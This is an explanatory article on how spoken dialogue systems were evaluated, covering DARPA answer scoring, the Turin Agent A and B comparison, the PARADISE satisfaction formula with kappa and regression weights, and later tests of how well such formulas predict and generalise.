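# Rating whole conversations: user satisfaction measures in spoken dialogue systems research and what RLHF left out

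## What is a spoken dialogue system, and why rate the whole conversation?

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that carries out a task with a person through several turns of speech. In the 1990s and 2000s, people usually used these systems over the telephone for simple tasks, such as checking train times, planning a flight, or listening to email. Research groups at telephone companies and universities built many of them and soon needed a way to judge how good each one was.

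At first, researchers mostly graded a spoken dialogue system's answers one at a time. During the 1990s, some concluded that they should grade the entire call instead. They asked callers afterward how satisfied they were, studied what affected the ratings, and later trained systems to raise those ratings. Today's language models also learn from people's judgements, but in the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge single replies.

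### From sound to answer

In *Conversational Interfaces*, Zue and Glass (2000) describe the parts of a typical system at the time. A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into words, and a language-understanding component turns those words into a compact record of what the caller wants. The dialogue manager uses that record to choose the next move, such as querying a database, asking for missing information or checking something doubtful. A generator then puts the reply into words, and a synthesiser speaks them.

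The record was usually a frame, a list of blanks ("slots") for the details the task needs. For a flight, these might be origin, destination, date and time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* that early commercial dialogue managers simply asked questions until every slot was full, queried the database and reported the result. Dialogos, an Italian railway timetable system, had four slots. Albesano, Baggia and colleagues report in *Dialogos* that its vocabulary had 3,471 words, including 2,983 station names.

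That many place names are hard to tell apart over a telephone, because the line carries only a narrow band of frequencies and adds noise. Callers also hesitate, start sentences over, shout, and use words outside the vocabulary. Albesano and colleagues had 493 people from all over Italy make 1,363 calls, and the recogniser's word accuracy (which falls with every word dropped, swapped or wrongly inserted) was 61%. Even so, 71.7% of the calls succeeded, counting a few in which the system fell back on a default date or time. The parser helped by looking only for words relevant to the timetable, and so got the meaning of 76% of the utterances. An average call of nearly ten utterances still had more than two misunderstandings, and most of the successful calls presumably recovered from at least one.

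### Confirmation, repair and initiative

A turn is whatever one party says before the other takes over, and an exchange is one system turn plus the user turn that follows it. Repair means correcting a misunderstanding, for example when the system asks the caller to repeat something or the caller objects to what the system just said.

Because the recogniser often makes mistakes, the system has to check what it heard. With explicit confirmation, it asks a yes-or-no question about whether it got the city right. With implicit confirmation, it includes what it understood in the next question, such as "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" Jurafsky and Martin describe the trade-off. A bare "no" is enough to correct an explicit question, but such questions take time and sound awkward. An implicit question adds no extra turn when the recogniser was right. When it was wrong, the caller has to notice,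 object and supply the right word, often in one free-form sentence that the recogniser may also get wrong. Corrections are harder to recognise than ordinary speech because frustrated callers talk louder and stretch their syllables. A system can also decide case by case, confirming explicitly only when the recogniser's confidence in its transcription is low.

Initiative means control over the direction of a conversation. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) gives two versions of a call to ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. Under system initiative, ELVIS offers a choice between reading and summarising, then asks how to select messages, then asks which sender. A caller who needs Kim's message about a meeting gets to it in four utterances. Under mixed initiative, ELVIS says it has the mail and waits. The caller asks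 for the messages from Kim and needs only two utterances. However, callers may not know what their options are, and they can say nearly anything, including things the system will not understand.

Researchers ran Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a human plays the part of the system, to learn what people would say to a machine that did not exist yet. Walker did this with six people before building ELVIS. Price's *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* describes a more elaborate setup from 1990 with two hidden operators. One typed out what the subject said, and the other looked up answers in an airline database. Apart from those answers, the second operator could send only a few stock messages, so the subject kept believing that a computer was responding.

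### Scoring one answer at a time

Price's recordings were material for a shared test. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding several groups to build systems that answered questions about air travel, and it wanted to compare them. Boisen and Bates, in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, explain how the scoring worked. For each recorded query the organisers prepared two reference answers, a minimum and a maximum, in the form of database entries. If the query was about a flight's arrival time, a system had to return at least the flight's identity and the time. It could add the name of the airline. If it threw in the fare or the meal service, the answer was wrong. A program did the comparing, and the groups agreed on about 60 rules of interpretation to keep it fair, down to which cities count as "near" an airport. A system could also decline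 to answer. The final score was

Score = % right − % wrong

so that, measured against a right answer, a wrong one cost twice as much as none.

This method was cheap and objective, and it let the groups compare their systems, but it worked best for isolated questions. In *Beyond Class A*, Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues found that only 63% of 774 training sentences from the first round were clear, answerable and free of context. A request for "the cheapest one", for example, can't be understood without knowing which flights the caller was looking at. They proposed giving each system the recorded query and the recorded screen before moving to the next query, so that it could follow the conversation. But as Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues pointed out in *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, a system tested this way only observes someone else's conversation.

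Recorded conversations are also hard to use as tests because what a caller says depends on how the system has just responded. In *Subject-Based Evaluation Measures for Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, Price, Hirschman and colleagues imagine a caller who wants to go to Dallas next Sunday. A system might ask where the caller is leaving from, ask for both cities, list every flight into Dallas, report that there are too many flights to show, or tell the caller to rephrase. "Boston" fully answers the first question but would be unclear after the second. In a recording, the caller keeps replying to the original system, whatever the system being tested says. Some groups found it too burdensome to resynchronise their systems with the recording, so the organisers left interactive dialogue out of the test.

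The scoring could therefore penalise good behaviour. In another of Price and colleagues' examples, a caller asks for flights from Boston to Dallas on a wide-body aircraft. The system admits that it missed the last part and lists all the Boston to Dallas flights, which could count as wrong. A system that asks a caller for the departure city gets no score, while one that lists every flight into Boston from anywhere is typically scored as correct. Polifroni and colleagues found another case in the February 1992 test, where a query mentioned travel "by six seat airplane" and the system took this to mean before six in the morning. No flight met either condition, so the empty answer matched the reference and counted as right.

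They also ran an experiment in which a higher score for answers did not always mean more success at the task. Fifteen people worked on travel problems with two versions of an MIT system, a stricter one that answered only when it could parse the whole sentence and a more permissive one that guessed from fragments. People found the correct solution 70% of the time with the stricter version and 90% with the permissive one, even though the permissive one gave wrong answers to 18% of queries and the stricter one to only 1%. On the hardest problem, the stricter version scored slightly higher, 51 to 49, but only 38% of its users (three of eight) solved the problem, compared with 71% (five of seven) for the other. These groups are tiny, and the researchers thought the problem had confused people. Still, a person can rephrase after a wrong answer and carry on, and a score for single answers doesn't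 measure that.

### Agents A and B

Unlike the MIT comparison, one in Turin had no likely winner. In 1993 the telecommunications laboratory CSELT had two dialogue managers for the same kind of railway service, running on the same recogniser and parser. Danieli and Gerbino tried both on 20 people who had never used a computerised telephone service and, two months later, on 15 of the laboratory's own staff, as reported in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*. Walker, Litman and colleagues later called the two managers Agent A and Agent B in *PARADISE*.

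Agent A confirms explicitly. In a sample call, the caller asks for a train from Torino to Milano, and the recogniser returns Trento instead of Torino. Agent A asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano. The caller says no, so it asks about Trento alone, then asks where the caller is leaving from. It then checks Torino, then Milano, and continues this way through the time of day. The caller speaks eight times before hearing of a train. Agent B confirms implicitly. It mistakes Milano for Merano and asks when the caller wants to leave from Merano. The caller objects, names the right city and asks for the evening. The caller hears of a train after speaking three times.

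| | A, new callers | B, new callers | A, staff | B, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average time | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| Turns spent on correction | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| System utterances judged appropriate | 77.6% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 56.5% |

Agent B takes about half as many turns as Agent A and roughly three-fifths of the time. Confirmation is only part of the reason. Callers could also ask A about fares and sleeping cars, which B did not cover, and B ended troubled calls after three requests to repeat by telling the caller to contact a human operator.

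Danieli and Gerbino concluded that A coped better with recognition errors, and their figures support that, but not necessarily that A was the better system. The per-utterance measures all favour A, partly because of how they are calculated. The correction rate is a share of all turns, so each trouble-free "yes" to a needless question lowers it. Multiplying the rate by the number of turns shows that, in the staff's calls, both agents spent about two turns per call on repair, B slightly fewer than A.

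B does better, however, on time per successful call, which is the average length of a call divided by the success rate. For new callers it was 6 minutes 46 seconds with A and 6 minutes 32 seconds with B, and for staff it was 5 minutes 20 seconds with A and 3 minutes 35 seconds with B. But this measure counts only the time a failed call took, not other consequences for the caller, such as a missed train.

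Walker and colleagues observed that Danieli and Gerbino had no way to determine whether A's success or B's efficiency mattered more. Scoring single utterances could not have settled this, because the answer depends on how much delay a caller will accept for a better chance of success. Danieli and Gerbino had given their callers a questionnaire, but they put the comments in a separate project report and did not use them in the comparison.

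### Success, effort or satisfaction

Walker considers three simple ways to score a whole conversation: whether the caller completed the task, how much effort it took, and how satisfied the caller was.

Task success, which looks like the obvious measure, gives the same mark to a one-minute call and a frustrating five-minute call if both succeed. On task success alone, A would win the Turin comparison whether or not callers minded the wait. Task success is also hard to measure. The 71.7% success rate of Dialogos rises to about 84% if calls that failed because of the caller's own behaviour are left out. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the task and can check the result, but in a public service the caller's goal is often unknown. Walker, Litman and colleagues note in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* that someone then has to judge subjectively whether the call achieved it.

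Effort is easy to log in turns or minutes, but the counts are hard to interpret. Ten turns is a lot for finding one train time and very few for booking a holiday with three flights and a hotel. A low count can also mean that the caller hung up in disgust after two turns. More effort doesn't reliably lead to more success, either. Walker gives the example of requiring confirmation of every utterance, which doesn't necessarily get more tasks done but makes callers significantly less satisfied. In Turin, the slower agent did succeed more often, so the relation between effort and success has to be measured for each system.

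User satisfaction comes closest to what the builder of a service wants to know. Price and colleagues planned to ask users to rate the solution found, the system's speed and the ease of learning to use it, among other things, from 1 to 5. Walker objects that a system cannot succeed unless it helps people complete their task, and satisfaction alone does not show whether it did. A caller who is quickly and politely given the wrong departure time may hang up satisfied. Opinions can also fail to reflect differences in performance. When Polifroni and colleagues asked ten of their subjects which MIT system they preferred, five chose the bolder one, one chose the cautious one and four had no preference, even though the number of problems solved differed between the two systems.

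A designer also can't tell from a rating alone whether to shorten the call or to confirm more carefully. That decision depends on how much a given gain in success raises satisfaction and how much each extra turn lowers it. Walker and colleagues proposed PARADISE in 1997 as a way to estimate both from callers' ratings.

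## How does PARADISE turn questionnaires into a formula for conversation quality?

PARADISE (Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation) uses an experiment with callers to work out which features of a call go with high and low ratings, and how much each one counts. The result is the performance function, a weighted sum that predicts user satisfaction from how much of the task succeeded and how much trouble the call took.

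Walker and colleagues took PARADISE's structure from decision theory, where an analyst splits a broad objective into narrower ones until each can be measured. Their broad objective is to maximise user satisfaction, which they split into maximising task success and minimising dialogue costs. A dialogue cost is anything in a conversation that a designer would want less of. Some costs concern efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the length of the call. Others concern quality, such as slow responses, inappropriate utterances and repairs. To learn how much, if at all, each of these factors matters to callers, researchers have people carry out set tasks with different versions of a system and rate each call.

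The rating can come from one question or several. In *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent*, Litman, Pan and Walker asked eight questions of people who had just used TOOT, an AT&T system for looking up train times by telephone. They asked whether the system was easy to understand, understood the caller, made the schedule easy to find, kept the right pace and worked as expected. They also asked how often it was slow to reply, whether callers knew what to say at each point, and whether they would use it regularly. Callers answered on scales such as "almost never" to "almost always", and the researchers converted each answer to a whole number and added them up to get the user satisfaction score for that call. Most of the questions included the phrase "this conversation", to keep people from rating the system in general. Researchers later disputed whether such different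 answers should be added together, but the rest of the method needs only a single number per call.

### Describing the task without the conversation

Agents A and B, the two dialogue managers from Turin, can help a caller find the same train through very different conversations. Comparing them fairly requires a description of the task that doesn't depend on how the conversation unfolds. Walker and colleagues use an attribute-value matrix, which lists the details the caller and the system must exchange and the values each detail can take. Their example reduces the Turin service to four cities and four trains.

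| Attribute | Possible values | Who has to learn it | Value in the sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System | Milano |
| Part of the day | Morning, evening | System | Evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | Caller | 8 pm |

The last column is the answer key for one task. A call succeeds completely if all four values have been communicated correctly by the end. The sample call with Agent A takes 23 utterances and the one with Agent B takes 10, but both match the key, so they get the same success score. Two such different strategies could not score equally under DARPA's reference answers, which specified the right response to each query.

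The matrix can describe more than timetable enquiries. If the service also sells tickets, the designer adds an attribute for the type of request, with "reserve" and "purchase" as its values. Walker and colleagues also write a matrix for a system that talks a person through repairing an electronic circuit. The attributes include which circuit it is, how it should behave, how it behaves now and what the fault is. But the method requires someone to write down the task in advance and to know what each caller was supposed to achieve.

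### Kappa as a measure of task success

Some tasks are easier than others to get right by luck, and the obvious measure of success, the share of values that match the key, doesn't account for this. A system that guesses is right half the time when choosing between morning and evening, but almost never when choosing among a hundred cities.

Walker and colleagues correct for this with the kappa coefficient, a statistic that researchers already used to check whether people agree when they sort things into categories. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, shows why raw agreement misleads. Two people who sort at random into two equally common categories agree half the time, and with four categories they agree a quarter of the time. If both put 95% of items into the same category, they agree 90.5% of the time without any skill. Kappa removes the agreement that chance would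 produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the actual share of agreements, and P(E) is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it is no better than chance. PARADISE treats the values conveyed in the calls as one sorter's choices and the keys as an expert sorter's.

To show the calculation, Walker and colleagues invented results for 100 calls with each agent, based loosely on the success rates that Danieli and Gerbino had found. They put these in a table (a confusion matrix) with a column for each value in the keys and a row for each value conveyed in the calls. For each agent, the caller should have left from Torino in 25 calls. With Agent A, 16 of these ended with Torino as the departure city and five with Trento. With Agent B, nine ended with Torino and six with Trento. The only mistakes in the table are those that nobody corrected. If the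 system mishears a city and the caller corrects it, the call still matches the key, and the problem is counted among the costs instead.

A hundred calls with four attributes each make 400 values. For Agent A, 318 of them match the key, so P(A) is 0.795. For Agent B, 236 match, so P(A) is 0.59. Chance agreement depends on how often each value occurs in the keys:

P(E) = Σ (tᵢ / T)²

tᵢ is the number of times value i occurs in the keys, T is the total of 400, and Σ sums over all the values. This gives 0.079 for both agents, since their callers had the same tasks. Kappa is then (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777 for Agent A, and the same formula gives 0.555 for Agent B.

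These figures are somewhat too high. As Walker and colleagues note, putting all the attributes into one table underestimates chance agreement, because it allows a random guess at the departure city to come out as "evening". As an alternative, they suggest computing kappa for each attribute and taking the average. On their invented data, that gives about 0.70 for A and 0.41 for B, so A still scores higher, and by a wider margin.

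Correcting for chance matters most when the tasks differ. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues compare TOOT with ELVIS, the system that read people their email. TOOT got a smaller share of values right, but its values were harder to guess, so the two systems had about the same kappa.

Kappa can also describe a single call. P(A) is then the share of that call's details that are right, while P(E) stays at 0.079. Kappa is 1 when all four details are right, 0.46 when two are right, and 0.19 when one is right. A call can therefore get partial credit, which a plain success rate doesn't allow.

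### Counting the costs

Some costs can be counted or timed automatically, but others require a person to label the transcript. To count repairs, for example, an annotator marks each utterance that is part of one. The annotator also tags each utterance with the attributes it helps to settle, so that researchers can assign its cost to a part of the task. "Where do you want to leave from?" is tagged with the departure city, and the greeting is tagged with all four attributes.

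In the sample call with Agent A, Walker and colleagues count 10 repair utterances, from Agent A's question about whether the caller wants to leave from Trento to the caller's confirmation of Milano as the destination. The call with Agent B has one, in which the caller objects to the wrong departure city and also asks to travel in the evening. It counts as half a repair because only half of the utterance is about the city.

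What counts as a repair affects the comparison. Agent A heard Milano correctly from the start, but its question about Milano and the caller's "yes" are both counted among the 10 repairs. Under this rule, an agent that explicitly confirms everything will have many repairs.

### The formula

The performance of a conversation is

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Kappa (κ) measures task success, and α is its weight. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of repair utterances, and wᵢ is its weight. The formula subtracts the weighted sum of all the costs because they lower performance.

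N puts everything on a common scale. Kappa usually lies between 0 and 1, a call may have 50 utterances, and a delay is a number of seconds, so a weight of 2 would mean something different for each. N turns each measurement into a Z score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely the values spread):

N(x) = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

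Walker and colleagues' example has 16 invented callers, eight for each agent. Their calls average 38.6 utterances, with a standard deviation of 18.9. Caller 5's call lasted 23 utterances, so its Z score is (23 − 38.6) / 18.9 = −0.83, which means it was somewhat shorter than average.

Multiple linear regression sets the weights to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the ratings people gave. Because all the measures are on the same scale, the size of a weight shows how strongly satisfaction varies with that measure when the others stay the same.

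The ratings need to be on this scale too. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, complain that Walker's group never mentioned this step. Multiplying the result by the standard deviation of the ratings and adding their average gives a prediction in the questionnaire's units.

### Sixteen invented callers

The 16 callers rated their calls from 1 to 6. Grouping the calls by agent and by whether all four details were correct shows the pattern that Walker and colleagues built into the data.

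| | Callers | Average rating | Average utterances | Average repair utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all details right | 6 | 2.3 | 43.5 | 26.0 |
| A, some details wrong | 2 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 30.0 |
| B, all details right | 4 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| B, some details wrong | 4 | 1.5 | 42.3 | 19.0 |

Callers are unhappy with either agent when the call goes wrong. Those who got everything right are delighted with B but fairly unhappy with A, which needed far more repairs to reach the same result.

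Walker and colleagues first ran the regression with kappa, the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances. Only kappa and repairs were statistically significant, so they dropped the utterance count and ran it again:

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in ratings (its R-squared). That is very high, but the data are made up, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real callers.

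Two of the callers had the sample calls described earlier. Caller 5 talked to Agent A and caller 11 to Agent B. Both got all four details right, so kappa is 1 for both. Across the 16 calls, kappa averages 0.747 with a standard deviation of 0.348, and repair utterances average 18.53 with a standard deviation of 12.30. For caller 5:

N(κ) = (1 − 0.747) / 0.348 = 0.727

N(repairs) = (10 − 18.53) / 12.30 = −0.694

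Performance = 0.40 × 0.727 − 0.78 × (−0.694) = 0.83

Caller 11 has the same N(κ), but only half a repair:

N(repairs) = (0.5 − 18.53) / 12.30 = −1.466

Performance = 0.40 × 0.727 − 0.78 × (−1.466) = 1.43

Back on the questionnaire's scale, the predicted ratings are about 4.3 and 5.4. The callers gave 4 and 6.

### Why the more successful agent loses

Agent A's average score over its eight callers is −0.44, and Agent B's is 0.44. Yet A did better on the task, with an average kappa of 0.83 against B's 0.66.

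A's lead in success adds only 0.10 to its score, while its repairs subtract 0.54. Repairs have almost twice the weight of kappa, and the agents differ by about 1.4 standard deviations in repairs, compared with 0.5 in kappa. Even if all of A's callers had got every detail right, A would still score about −0.25 on the same scale.

The weights also give an exchange rate between success and trouble, which Danieli and Gerbino lacked. In this example, getting four details right in a call instead of two adds as much to performance as avoiding about ten repair utterances. A designer could use this rate to decide whether to add another round of confirmation.

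The difference between the agents was not quite significant (p < .07), meaning if the agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large up to 7% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. Walker and colleagues call the difference a trend and think more callers would probably make it significant.

B wins on invented data, so the result doesn't settle the original comparison in Turin. In the invented data, A's calls average 27 repairs, more than half of their utterances, against 10 for B. In the real trial, Danieli and Gerbino's figures for new callers work out to only about two correction turns per call with A and three with B. The same weights might well have given A the higher score there, and the real callers' ratings might also have produced different weights.

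### What it means for a measure to drop out

The final formula leaves out the number of utterances, even though the invented callers disliked long calls. Taken alone, the utterance count predicts their ratings slightly better than the repair count does (a correlation of −0.91 against −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). But long calls also tended to have many repairs (the two counts have a correlation of 0.91), so the utterance count adds little once the formula includes repairs.

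With measures this similar, the choice between them can change the other weights. Running the regression on the same 16 callers with utterances in place of repairs gives

Performance = 0.23 × N(κ) − 0.81 × N(utterances)

and an R-squared of 87%, nearly as good as before. But the weight of task success has fallen from 0.40 to 0.23. Someone who had logged only utterances would conclude that success matters much less to callers, even though the callers and their ratings are the same.

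Hajdinjak and Mihelič warn that when two measures have a correlation above 0.7, small changes in the data can greatly change the weights. They advise removing one of the two before the regression. That makes the weights more stable, but an experimenter still can't tell whether callers minded the repairs themselves or the time they took. To find out, the experimenter would need long calls with few repairs, or short calls with many.

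### Scoring part of a conversation

A rating for a whole call doesn't show which part went badly. But each utterance is tagged with the attributes it concerns, so Walker and colleagues can compute kappa and the costs for just one part of a call, such as the part about the departure city. They then apply the weights from the whole calls.

Their example compares how the two agents repair a wrong departure city. For Agent A, 78% of the departure cities came out right, and chance agreement is 0.265, so kappa is 0.70. For Agent B, kappa is 0.33. Walker and colleagues assume that A needs 6 repair utterances on average and B 1.38. They then normalise these figures, using only data from comparable strategies, meaning ones that apply at the same point in a conversation and have the same effect:

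Performance of A's repair = 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28

Performance of B's repair = 0.40 × (−0.71) − 0.78 × (−0.94) = 0.45

An agent that could use either method should therefore repair a departure city as B does, even though A's method gets the city right more often.

Scoring the parts of a call separately would let researchers test several design choices in one experiment. If A and B also differed in how they read out the departure times, a score for the whole call would mix the effects of both differences, but scores for the parts could separate them.

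But the callers gave one rating for the entire call, not for the repair, so the weights describe how ratings vary with the success and repairs of entire calls. Applying the weights to part of a call assumes that success and repairs affect satisfaction with that part in the same proportions as they affect satisfaction with the whole call. Walker and colleagues state this assumption and think that theories of how conversations follow the structure of a task support it, but they say that someone should test it. The assumption could easily fail, because a caller may hardly notice three repairs at the start of a call but be furious about three just before the end.

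The normalisation in this example is also weak. It uses only two kappas, one for each agent, and two different values are always 0.71 standard deviations from their mean, however far apart they are. The 0.71 in the calculation therefore shows that A was more successful at this repair, but not by how much.

### What the formula assumes and leaves out

The performance function adds success and costs, so a repair lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the caller gets the right train. Walker and colleagues chose this form because success and costs seemed independent in the sense that decision theory requires. They acknowledge that later data might show otherwise, and that the formula would then need terms that let the effect of one measure depend on another.

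The example in the PARADISE paper shows how adding can go wrong. The formula gives 0.54 to a hypothetical call with no repairs in which only one of the four details comes out right, but only 0.20 to Caller 4, who got all four right after 20 repair utterances. None of the 16 callers had a smooth call that failed, so the ratings don't show how people would react to one, and the formula just extends a straight line.

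Kappa also treats all correct answers alike. An agent that finds an express train gets no more credit than one that finds a slow local train leaving at an acceptable time, and it gets none for useful information the caller didn't ask for. This could bias comparisons against more helpful systems, because a better solution may take a longer conversation. Walker and colleagues suggest using a version of kappa that allows for degrees of agreement, or replacing it with a task-specific measure of success. The method also doesn't distinguish between a wrong answer and no answer, as their later paper points out, even though a wrong answer is usually worse for someone about to leave for the station.

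They also warn against carrying a formula over to another system or task without checking it, because its weights come from particular callers, tasks and agents. Only repeated experiments can show which factors matter in general. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), people now use PARADISE much less because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it to assess well.

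### Weights from callers and weights from designers

Before PARADISE, Walker had proposed scoring conversations by a weighted sum of success and costs. However, she had to assume the weights, and which strategy came out best depended partly on those assumptions. The DARPA scoring rule had the same problem, because the organisers decided how heavily to penalise a wrong answer, and no observation could have shown that they were mistaken.

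Weights estimated from ratings can be tested and found wrong. A low R-squared means that the formula predicts ratings poorly, and the regression also shows whether a cost has a detectable effect on them. A designer who believes that callers care mostly about speed can check that belief against the data.

The weights also depend on what varied in the experiment. If every call succeeded, kappa would be the same for everyone and the regression could give it no weight, even though callers would have minded failing. Hajdinjak and Mihelič came close to this when a human operator did the listening for their system. Kappa averaged 0.94 and 0.98 in their two experiments, and it predicted satisfaction less well than it usually does. A designer can give success a large weight even when failures are rare, but a regression can do so only if enough calls fail.

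The weights PARADISE derives from callers' ratings also aren't necessarily the right ones to build a service on. Callers can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so a railway company that has to deal with the missed trains may want accuracy to count for more than it does in those ratings. PARADISE estimates what affects callers' satisfaction, but the company still has to decide whether to give task success more weight.

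Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from kappa and the costs alone, without asking callers for ratings. Walker and colleagues already proposed using such predictions as a reward for a system to learn from. Both uses depend on how accurate the formula is on real calls.

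## How well do these formulas predict satisfaction, and do they carry over to other systems?

With real callers, PARADISE formulas typically explain roughly 25% to 60% of the variation in satisfaction, far less than the 92% in the invented example. They are usually less accurate for callers whose ratings were not used to fit the formula, and often less accurate still on a different system.

### The Communicator trials

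DARPA's Communicator programme provided a large test. Companies and universities built telephone systems for planning trips, and recruited callers tried nine of them in June 2000. Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues report in *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems* that all nine allowed some mixed initiative but had different recognisers, dialogue managers, voices and travel databases. Each caller spoke to every system within a few days, planning seven set trips and two of their own. After each call, they rated their satisfaction on a questionnaire scored from 5 to 25.

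Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, applied PARADISE to the 662 calls. Standard measures from the system logs accounted for 37% of the variation in satisfaction, close to the 39% that Walker obtained for ELVIS. Adding measures based on DATE raised the 37% figure by five percentage points. DATE is a scheme that Walker and Passonneau had devised for labelling each system utterance with its purpose. For example, "Flying to Detroit" is an implicit confirmation of the destination. With these labels, a formula can distinguish ten turns spent presenting flights from ten turns spent asking for the date.

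These percentages make the predictions sound better than they are. Predicting the average rating for every call would give a typical error of one standard deviation. A formula with an R-squared of 37% has a typical error of √(1 − 0.37) = 0.79 standard deviations, and one with 42% has a typical error of 0.76.

In 2001 the organisers made the trial more realistic. Frequent travellers called a toll-free number over six months, each using only one of eight systems, and more than half of the calls were about trips they actually had to plan. Some callers also planned assigned trips, several of which had multiple stops, a hotel and a rental car. Callers in 2000 had read dates off a printed table in stilted phrases, so in 2001 the organisers played recorded descriptions instead. In *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues compared the formula for these 1,242 calls with one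 for the calls from 2000.

| Measure | Weight in 2000 | Weight in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Sentence recognition | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (errors) |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of system turns | 0.14 (time) | 0.41 (words) |
| Caller and system talking at once | – | −0.15 |
| Words per caller turn | – | 0.04 |
| R-squared | 38% | 27% |

The four measures in the 2000 formula are also the four strongest in the 2001 formula, but their relative weights changed. A one-standard-deviation change in task completion affected predicted satisfaction almost three times as much as the same change in duration in 2000, but less than duration did in 2001. A designer deciding whether to add a confirmation step could have reached opposite conclusions from the two formulas. Walker and colleagues think duration may have gained weight because the systems had become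 better at completing trips.

Longer system turns were associated with higher satisfaction in both years, which is odd if longer turns are supposed to lower it. Perhaps systems took longer turns when they had found suitable flights to describe than when they were still asking for the date.

Walker and colleagues attributed the lower R-squared in 2001 to variety, since the trips differed more in difficulty, there were two groups of callers, and people used one system for months instead of trying them all in a few days. But variety alone doesn't lower R-squared. If harder trips had only made calls longer, less successful and less satisfying, the formula would have captured that. More of the variation in satisfaction must have come from things the formula did not include. For example, callers may have had different standards of comparison, because someone who has used only one system can't tell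 whether it is unusually good the way someone who has just tried nine can.

### Which predictors recur

Recognition accuracy appears repeatedly in PARADISE formulas, and so does whether callers think they completed the task. In *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, Hone and Graham (2000) report that Kamm, Litman and Walker found both factors in a 1998 experiment, along with the number of times callers asked for help. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) recall that some researchers had expected spoken dialogue systems to succeed or fail almost entirely on recognition accuracy.

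Perceived completion is an awkward predictor because callers report it themselves, and in the 2001 Communicator trial they did so in the same survey as their satisfaction. An irritated caller may answer every question negatively, which would make completion look more important than it is. A company that wants to predict satisfaction without a survey can't use this measure.

### Carrying a formula to another system

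In *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) asked whether one formula could serve several systems. In a companion paper, *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Performance*, Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) fitted models to some calls and tested them on others, across two systems, different experimental conditions and different groups of users. The models generalised well across both systems, and Walker and colleagues called them a first approximation to a general model.

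Later results were less encouraging. *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems* (Möller, 2005) found in two experiments that changing either the users or the system's configuration significantly affected how well a model predicted ratings. *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems* (Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, 2009) reported that nobody had yet found a single model for different systems and users.

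Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller (2010), in *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, tried to build one from three sets of conversations:

- 45 calls by 15 people to three commercial public transport services
- 200 calls by 40 people to BoRIS, a restaurant guide
- 196 conversations between 14 people and INSPIRE, a system for controlling lamps, a television and other household devices by voice

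They reduced the ratings to three levels (below fair, fair and above fair) and predicted each person's ratings with models trained on other people's data. They used two types of model, one based on totals for the whole conversation and the other on the order of events.

When Engelbrecht and colleagues trained the totals model on the transport calls alone, its predictions had a correlation of −0.24 with the actual ratings across all three sets, so higher predictions tended to go with lower ratings. Training on all three sets raised the correlation to 0.42. The same change raised the correlation for the model based on the order of events from 0.32 to 0.46. They also combined several models, relying mainly on those that agreed with each other, which made the predictions more dependable but not much more accurate. The highest correlation in any of their tests was 0.51, equivalent to an R-squared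 of about 26%. They considered their results too low for practical use but were encouraged that a modest amount of data from other systems helped.

How well a formula carries over probably depends on how similar the systems are. There is little reason to expect the same weights to work for both planning a train journey and turning on a lamp.

### Adding chalk to cheese

A formula can also predict satisfaction badly because the score it was built to predict is a poor measure of satisfaction. Hone and Graham reviewed the questionnaires that researchers were using for speech systems, including an earlier version of the one behind PARADISE. For nearly all of them, researchers had picked questions that seemed right at the time, without a theory or a proper study to support them. They also hadn't checked whether the answers measured acceptance of the system, or whether the same person would answer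 similarly on another day.

The PARADISE researchers also added up the answers to their questionnaire. Hone and Graham argue that a total is meaningful only if all the questions measure the same thing. On the PARADISE questionnaire, two callers could have the same total even though one found the system clear but slow and the other found it fast but confusing.

They give an example of how insensitive an overall score can be. McInnes and colleagues tested perfect, intermediate and low-accuracy versions of one interface, and the overall ratings did not differ, even with a large sample. The questionnaire was not the PARADISE one, but its designers combined the answers in a similar way, by averaging them.

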